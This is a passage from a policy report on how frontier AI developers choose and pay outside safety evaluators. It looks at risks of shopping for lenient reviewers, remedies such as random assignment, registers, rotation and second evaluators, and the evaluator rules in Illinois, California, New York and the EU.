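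Developers could also exploit conflict-of-interest rules. A developer that wanted to avoid A could offer A a consulting contract, which would disqualify A from the draw if A accepted. The agency could discourage this by asking evaluators to choose in advance between consulting for frontier developers and evaluating them.

### How assigned credit ratings stalled in the United States

Congress once came close to requiring something very similar for bond ratings. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that packaged mortgages into securities could show a planned deal to several rating agencies, hear what grade each was likely to give, and hire the most generous. Agencies earned most of their fee only if hired, so these private consultations also rewarded them for being lenient.

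In May 2010, the Senate voted 64 to 35 for an amendment by Al Franken, a Democrat from Minnesota. The amendment would have created a board, overseen by the SEC, to assign a credit rating agency to give each new structured security its first rating. Investors would have held most of the seats. The board could have used a lottery or given more work to agencies with better records, but it could not have considered which agency the issuer preferred. Issuers would still have paid, and could have bought further ratings from any agency they liked.

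The amendment was dropped in negotiations with the House. Section 939F of the Dodd-Frank Act, which became law that July, instead required the SEC to study the idea for up to two years. The SEC was then to set up an assignment system "as the Commission determines is necessary or appropriate". If it acted, it had to use the Senate's design unless it found a better one. But the law set no deadline for a decision after the study, and its wording let the SEC decide that no system was needed.

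The SEC published its study in December 2012. It did not recommend the Senate's system or any other, but proposed a meeting where supporters and critics could discuss the options. That meeting took place in May 2013. In 2014 the SEC adopted new rules on rating agencies' internal controls, conflicts of interest and disclosures, but it has never set up an assignment system.

Critics of assignment argued that agencies would have less reason to improve if work came to them automatically, that an agency might receive securities it did not understand, and that investors might mistake an assigned rating for a government endorsement. These objections were plausible, but the Senate's design answered some of them by letting the board consider each agency's capacity and past performance. The idea probably stalled because Congress ordered a study instead of making a decision. By the time the study was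 finished, the crisis was four years old, and the SEC had many other rules to write.

A milder SEC rule already required issuers of these securities to share their data with agencies they had not hired, so that those agencies could publish unsolicited ratings and expose lenient ones. Agencies made little use of the data because nobody paid them for the work. AI developers could likewise give access to evaluators they had not chosen, but few evaluators could afford to accept unless a fund covered the cost.

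A random assignment rule for AI would be more likely to survive if the law created the board and set a deadline for it to start work. Lawmakers would also need to act while the public still clearly remembered developers' own accidents. Even then, assigning reviewers to AI developers would be harder than assigning rating agencies to bonds would have been, because agencies rate thousands of securities and an occasional bad match matters little.

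### Standard terms, registers and reasons for dismissal

Some safeguards leave the choice with the developer but make shopping for a lenient reviewer harder or easier to notice. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement under which auditors would define their own criteria, instead of just checking the company's preferred approach, and adjust the scope of an audit as problems emerge. Companies would get a structured chance to correct factual errors but no undue influence over the conclusions. If every contract also set a minimum time and level of access, an evaluator could not win business by offering a three-day test.

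Standard terms would do less to prevent lenient judgement. Two evaluators could spend the same number of days with the same documents, and one could still resolve every doubt in the developer's favour. Standard terms also wouldn't reveal how many evaluators a developer had consulted.

A public register of engagements would keep developers from picking the most lenient reviewer. Before testing began, the developer and the evaluator would each record their names, the model, the dangers being studied and the planned report date. If a developer registered four evaluators and published one report, readers would know to ask about the other three. Leading medical journals adopted a similar rule in 2005, when they stopped publishing new clinical trials that researchers had not registered before enrolling patients. California created a registry of evaluators in September, but a list of evaluators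 would not reveal private consultations unless it also recorded which developers each evaluator had worked for.

The three largest credit rating agencies agreed to something like this in a 2008 settlement with New York's attorney general. They promised to charge for preliminary reviews of mortgage securities even if the issuer then hired another agency. They also promised to disclose which deals they had reviewed, so that investors could see when an issuer had asked an agency for a rating and not used it.

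Developers would object that a register entry for an unreleased model could alert competitors to an upcoming launch, so a regulator might have to keep some entries secret until release. Developers also hire outsiders for ordinary advice, which a register should not discourage. But exempting advice would be risky, because a developer could call every engagement advice until it saw the result. It would be safer to register all outside tests of a frontier model for the listed dangers and let the parties state each test's purpose. This would rule out the silent exit option that METR offered in its pilot, and some companies might refuse to join a voluntary scheme without that option.

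Rules could also require a developer that dismissed a strict evaluator to explain why. American public companies must report a change of auditor within four business days and disclose recent disagreements over accounting. The departing auditor then writes a letter saying whether it agrees with what the company reported. To discourage companies from shopping for a favorable opinion, the rules also require them to disclose whether they consulted the new auditor beforehand about certain accounting questions or the opinion it might give.

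For AI, the rule would need to cover contracts that a developer does not renew, since most engagements are short and a developer can drop an evaluator by letting its contract end. The developer's explanation would probably be bland. Readers would learn more from the evaluator's letter, provided that no confidentiality agreement could block it. But an evaluator that hoped to work for other developers might hesitate to write frankly.

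### Rotation and second evaluators

Rotation limits how long an evaluator can stay with one developer. This keeps the relationship from becoming too comfortable and gives the evaluator a reason to be careful, since a successor will soon read its files. But if the developer chooses each successor, rotation gives it regular opportunities to pick a lenient one. In the invented example, a developer required to change evaluators every term could alternate between D and C. The average chance of clearing an unsafe model would then be 0.325, lower than with D alone but well above the 0.20 under a lottery.

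Rotation also wastes what an evaluator has learned about the developer's systems, so a newcomer may miss problems that its predecessor would have recognised. As a compromise, American law requires the partner who leads an audit to be replaced after five years but lets the firm stay. The European Union generally requires large listed companies to change firms as well, but only after ten years. Frontier AI changes too fast for ten-year terms. Evaluators could instead serve fixed terms of about three years, with a handover period and a rule that the developer can't dismiss them early without cause. This might preserve most of the knowledge and also protect strict evaluators.

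Using two evaluators per developer looks more promising. If D and C both had to clear the model and their errors were independent, the chance of a wrong clearance would be 0.5 × 0.15, or 0.075. That is lower than under a lottery among A, B and C, even though the developer would have picked the two most lenient evaluators available. If D also made every error C made, the chance would be 0.15. The rule depends on both evaluators being free to publish, because otherwise the developer could withhold the less favorable report.

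Using two evaluators would produce more false alarms. If each evaluator judged a safe model unsafe one time in ten, two independent evaluators would produce at least one false alarm 19 per cent of the time. When the two disagreed, somebody would have to decide between them, perhaps a government tester or a third evaluator drawn by lot. France has long required companies that publish consolidated accounts to have two auditors, who share the work and sign a joint opinion. For AI, separate opinions would be more useful, because readers could see where the evaluators disagreed.

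The researchers' open letter on embedded evaluators also asks companies to give several groups the same access as their own safety staff. Anthropic expects developers to work with more than one evaluator at once, and its deal with Accenture is not exclusive, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. But several evaluators provide a second opinion only if they examine the same dangers. If one reviews biological weapons and another reviews automated research, no other evaluator checks whether either was too lenient.

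If five developers each needed two evaluators, every round of reports would require ten evaluations from what CNBC calls "a handful of small third-party groups". Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has warned against letting a handful of entities control oversight. Where only two evaluators are competent to test for a danger, requiring both would leave the developer no choice of reviewer, provided both had enough staff. If they didn't, a regulator could require the second evaluation only for the most capable new models, or ask a government institute to provide it.

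## What do existing laws and codes require of evaluators?

Illinois is the only American state that requires frontier developers to hire an outside auditor, starting in 2028. California has passed rules for AI auditors but does not require developers to hire one, and New York's lawmakers dropped an audit requirement from their law before finishing it. The European Union's code of practice asks developers to bring in outside evaluators before releasing a model. Of the four jurisdictions, only the EU had evaluator rules fully in effect in December 2026.

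### Illinois: a yearly audit that the developer arranges

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. The audit requirement covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the threshold in Anthropic's framework, and that earned more than $500 million in the previous year. From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after first meeting those conditions, each developer must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the act's main safety section. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, the delay gives the field about a year and a half to build the necessary expertise.

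The safety section requires a developer to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which the act defines as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The auditor would therefore mostly check whether the developer followed its own framework. The audit happens once a year and no release depends on it, so PYMNTS's *Illinois Governor Signs AI Safety Regulation Requiring Yearly LLM Audits* overstates the law when it reports that companies must prove their most powerful systems are safe before the public gets them.

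The same section also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. To check compliance, an auditor might have to assess whether the developer had good grounds for calling a model safe. This would bring the audit closer to the review of risk reports that Anthropic proposes. But the developer negotiates the audit contract, so it could try to keep the audit narrow.

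The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and show that it is competent, including by having employed or contracted with people who understand frontier model safety. No state body approves auditors in advance. An accounting firm that brought in a few specialists would probably qualify, much like the consortia that Brundage and colleagues expect. METR has the technical expertise but might need help with the auditing standards.

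The attorney general can sue a developer that fails to get a proper audit, and could presumably argue that an audit by an unqualified auditor is not a proper one. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The maximum fine for a first violation is more than the cost of a $600,000 audit, but it is only 0.2 per cent of the revenue of the smallest company the duty covers, so the fine alone would not deter a developer with something serious to hide.

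### What the Illinois auditor may see and say

SB 315 entitles the auditor to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of the documents the developer publishes under the act. The developer may require the auditor to read documents on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. The act sets no minimum time for the audit and does not mention testing the models.

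The auditor's report must describe the audit's methods, the company's internal controls and any material departures from the safety section. It must also list everyone who worked on the audit and disclose their conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it. The names may be useful because journalists and researchers could look up where those people used to work.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish it with a summary, even if the results are bad. The developer makes the redactions itself and may remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger cyber security, public safety or national security, but it must describe and justify what it removes. It must keep the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years, as the law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes.

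State officials can ask for the report too, but the developer may redact their copy. The act exempts unredacted audit reports from public-records requests, which suggests lawmakers expected officials to obtain some of them. It gives the auditor no right to publish anything itself or to dispute a redaction in public, which METR can do under its agreement with Anthropic.

When large developers release a new model, they must also summarise the extent to which third-party evaluators took part in assessing its catastrophic risks. They do not have to name the evaluators.

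### California: rules for auditors, but no duty to hire one

On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills about AI auditors. One of them creates a registry of AI auditors, which will open by January 2029 (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). From then on, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering. The law defines such an audit as one of the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law.

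That definition may leave out much of the work that frontier evaluators do. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks. Checking whether Anthropic had followed its framework would probably be a covered audit. Testing whether a model could help make a biological weapon might not be, because it would measure the model's capabilities rather than the company's controls.

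As with a licence, an auditor can't legally do the work without registration, but the state does not examine applicants. An auditor submits its name, any accreditations, the California laws it audits under, a description of up to 500 words, and its standard operating procedure. The agency publishes this information next to a notice that registration is not an endorsement. Auditors don't have to list their clients, so the registry would not expose private consultations.

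The rules on conduct are stricter. An auditor may not take on a client if the auditor has a financial, business, employment or other tie that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. Reasonable pay for the audit does not by itself count as such a tie. The auditor may not audit its own work, and its staff may not seek or discuss a job with the client while working on the audit.

These rules would affect Larch, the invented firm with close ties to the developer Northfield, more than the Illinois act would. The table shows a case in which Larch's next job is an audit of Northfield's safeguards and both laws apply.

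| Tie | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|
| Northfield provides 60% of Larch's income | Probably allowed | Unclear; reasonable pay is allowed, but such heavy dependence might impair independence |
| The founder owns Northfield shares | Unclear whether the ban covers her personal shares; Larch discloses them if she works on the audit | Probably barred while she owns them |
| The engineer left Northfield's safeguards team five months ago | Allowed, but Larch probably has to disclose her old job | She can't work on the audit for another seven months |

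The Illinois entries are uncertain because SB 315 bars an audit if the developer or the auditor has a "financial interest" in the other, but does not define the phrase. The act allows developers to pay their auditors if the pay does not depend on the result, so an ordinary fee evidently does not count as a financial interest. Accenture's joint business group with Anthropic would be harder to classify. California's wording seems more likely to apply to that group because it covers business relationships.

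Earlier versions of AB 1405 barred an auditor from accepting a job with a client for 12 months after the audit. Under the final text, an auditor may start discussing a job with the client as soon as the audit ends.

The law treats licensed accountants as meeting its independence rules if they follow their own profession's rules, and complaints about them go to the state's accountancy board. The profession's independence rules are long established, but an accountancy board is likely to know much more about a firm's shareholdings than about whether its staff understood how a model was tested.

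Fees from auditors will help pay for the registry. The agency that will run it estimated that an earlier version would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). If 50 auditors registered and their fees had to cover the lower figure, each would owe $100,000 a year, which a large accounting firm could pay easily but a small non-profit could not. The final version may cost less, or attract many more auditors from outside frontier AI.

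### How SB 813 changed before it passed

The other California law, SB 813, creates a voluntary status for auditors with proven expertise in AI risk. In 2025 its author, Senator Jerry McNerney, proposed that private bodies certify AI models. Later versions of the bill, which appear in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), dropped much of that plan.

At first, the attorney general would have designated these bodies for three-year terms. A developer sued over an injury or property damage could have used a certificate from one of them as an affirmative defence, which can defeat a claim even if the facts alleged are true. An amendment reduced this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the plaintiff could try to rebut. It also required the attorney general to write conflict-of-interest rules for the certifiers.

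The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom as the source of the bill. By January 2026 McNerney had dropped the certificates and the legal protection. Instead, a new state commission would have designated "independent verification organisations". A later version would have required the commission to write two sets of standards for auditors, a minimum based on California law and a more advanced set based on emerging best practice. The final bill has no commission and gives a smaller role to the Government Operations Agency, which will also run the auditor registry.

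Removing the legal protection probably made the law safer but less effective. If a certificate could defeat a lawsuit, developers would have a strong reason to look for the most lenient certifier. Without that protection, they have less reason to take part. Under the remaining clause, an audit done to a recognised standard is relevant in a lawsuit but does not settle it, so a developer might still want one to show a jury.

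Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency has until January 2028 to write criteria for designating organisations and procedures for suspending them. These must cover technical expertise, independence and, for suspensions, lapses in cyber security. A designated organisation may charge a reasonable market rate to the developer it assesses, but its pay can't depend on the result. It must tell the state every year about changes in its funding.

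The agency must also hold working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. It decides what the final criteria say and publishes them, which meets two of Khan's three conditions for industry involvement in standards. The law does not include her third condition, validation by independent experts. It also sets no deadline for designating the first organisation, so the agency could finish its criteria on time and still leave developers with nobody to hire. The SEC's instructions on assigned credit ratings had a similar gap.

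Under SB 813, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, no developer has to hire one of these organisations. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney describes the law as a voluntary, flexible framework and says it carries out one of the main recommendations of the governor's expert panel on AI.

### New York: the audit that dropped out

The original version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act would have required large developers to hire third-party auditors. Lawmakers removed that requirement in an amendment before the final round of negotiations, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

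New York's RAISE Act still requires a large developer's published framework to explain how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. California's 2025 act requires the same kind of description. Neither law sets qualifications for those third parties or bars them from having ties to the developer. A developer that used outside testers very little could probably comply by saying so.

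The RAISE Act may still become more demanding. It creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services with the power to write rules. The department may consider further reporting or publication requirements, so it might be able to make developers disclose who tested a model, who paid and how long the testers had. A rule that brought back the audit would be harder to defend, because lawmakers took it out.

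Large developers will pay for this office in proportionate shares, and SB 315 makes them cover the cost of running the Illinois scheme in the same way. Both arrangements resemble a pooled fund, but the money pays for officials, and in Illinois each developer will still pay its own auditor.

### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers to evaluate general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, a category that normally includes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The act does not require outsiders to do the testing. The voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes further, and companies that sign it can rely on it to show that they comply with the act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

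Under the safety chapter, independent external evaluators must test a new model for systemic risks, in addition to the developer's own tests. The chapter names four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation. A developer may skip external evaluation for one of these risks if the model is at least as safe on that risk as a model that has already been fully assessed.

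A developer may also go ahead without outside evaluators if it can't find anyone qualified. To use this exception, it must have started looking early, for example with a public call that stays open for 20 business days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, and explain to the European AI Office why no outside evaluator took part.

Some exception of this kind is hard to avoid while there are so few evaluators. But a developer could create the shortage itself by offering terms that no careful evaluator would accept. The code limits this by requiring developers to give evaluators adequate access, information and time, and the AI Office could ask to see what the developer had offered.

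A qualified evaluator needs expertise in the risk concerned, skill and experience in testing models, suitable information security, and an agreement to protect confidential information. The code treats evaluators as independent if they do not depend on the developer financially, operationally or through its management, and reach their conclusions free from its control. California's SB 813 uses very similar wording but leaves out financial dependence. The code does not say how large a fee would make an evaluator dependent, so it is unclear whether a firm like Larch would count as independent.

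The developer still chooses the evaluator before release, and usually pays any fee. It must explain its choice to the AI Office and supply any available report from the evaluator, but the public may see only a summary. After release, signatories promise to give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including versions with the fewest safeguards. They may not retaliate against evaluators who publish their findings responsibly. A lenient report before release would be riskier for a developer if a stricter evaluator could contradict it a few months later. But as with unsolicited credit ratings, the access may go unused if nobody pays for the work.

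The European Commission gained the power to enforce these parts of the AI Act on 2 August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million, far more than the Illinois penalties.

The Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do it. The experts must be independent of every AI provider, and the developer has no say in choosing them. This is the strongest protection against evaluator shopping in any of these laws, but it applies only when the Commission decides to investigate, not to every new model.

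### The federal draft

A Republican and a Democrat in Congress have released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. As DLA Piper described it in July 2026, the federal government would license and oversee independent verification organisations, which large frontier developers would have to hire for audits. The draft would thus combine licensing, which Illinois lacks, with compulsory audits, which California lacks. Weil's objection to the FRONTIER Act also applies here, because developers would still hire their own auditors.

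A discussion draft invites comments and has no legal force. Any bill introduced in the current Congress will lapse unless it becomes law before the session ends on 3 January 2027. Even before the White House accord, the law firm Crowell & Moring wrote in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* that federal legislation was unlikely in the near term. The firm thinks the California, New York and Illinois acts have in effect created a national standard.

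Illinois's SB 315 provides for a future federal law by letting the state recognise federal rules that require equivalent or stricter audits. A developer that follows those rules will then count as complying with the Illinois act, and one that breaks them would also violate state law. Federal rules with weaker audits would not qualify, though Congress could still override the state's requirements.

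### Which remedies have become law?

The table covers the American laws that have passed and the EU's rules.

| Law or code | Qualification | Conflict-of-interest rules | Pooled funding | Safeguards against evaluator shopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 (audits from 2028) | Competence required; no state approval | Financial interests barred; staff conflicts disclosed | None for auditors; developers share the state's costs | Developer must publish the audit report |
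| California AB 1405 (registration from 2029) | Registration and a competent team required | Ties that impair independence barred; 12-month wait for some former employees | None | None |
| California SB 813 (criteria due by 2028) | Voluntary designation by the state | Independence criteria; yearly reports on funding changes | None | None |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | None | None | None for evaluators; developers share the state's costs | None |
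| EU AI Act and code of practice (enforceable since August 2026) | Expertise, security and confidentiality required of evaluators | No financial, operational or management dependence | None | Developer explains its choice; Commission can appoint its own experts |

Lawmakers have done the most to regulate conflicts of interest, perhaps because they could borrow rules from accounting. They have been more cautious about qualifications, and none of these laws requires an evaluator to pass an examination before starting work. Pooled funding and random assignment of evaluators are still only proposals everywhere.

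The recorded reasons for leaving requirements out mostly concern timing, cost and consistency. Illinois delayed its audits, which gives auditors time to prepare. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that New York's final amendments brought its law closer to California's, which had no audit duty. SB 813 directs the agency to avoid making companies repeat similar audits, and its sponsor presents the bill's flexibility as a strength.

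Pooled funding and random assignment seem to have received little consideration on their merits. None of the versions of the two California bills that CalMatters summarises would have taken the choice of auditor away from the developer or paid auditors from a common fund. Politics may be part of the reason. OpenAI endorsed SB 315, which lets it choose its own auditor, and might have been less enthusiastic about a bill that assigned one at random.

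Illinois lawmakers will have an early chance to reconsider the act, because the state's emergency management agency must report on it and recommend any changes by 1 January 2029 and every year after that. The first report may come too soon to be of much use, because the act sets no deadline for finishing the first audits.
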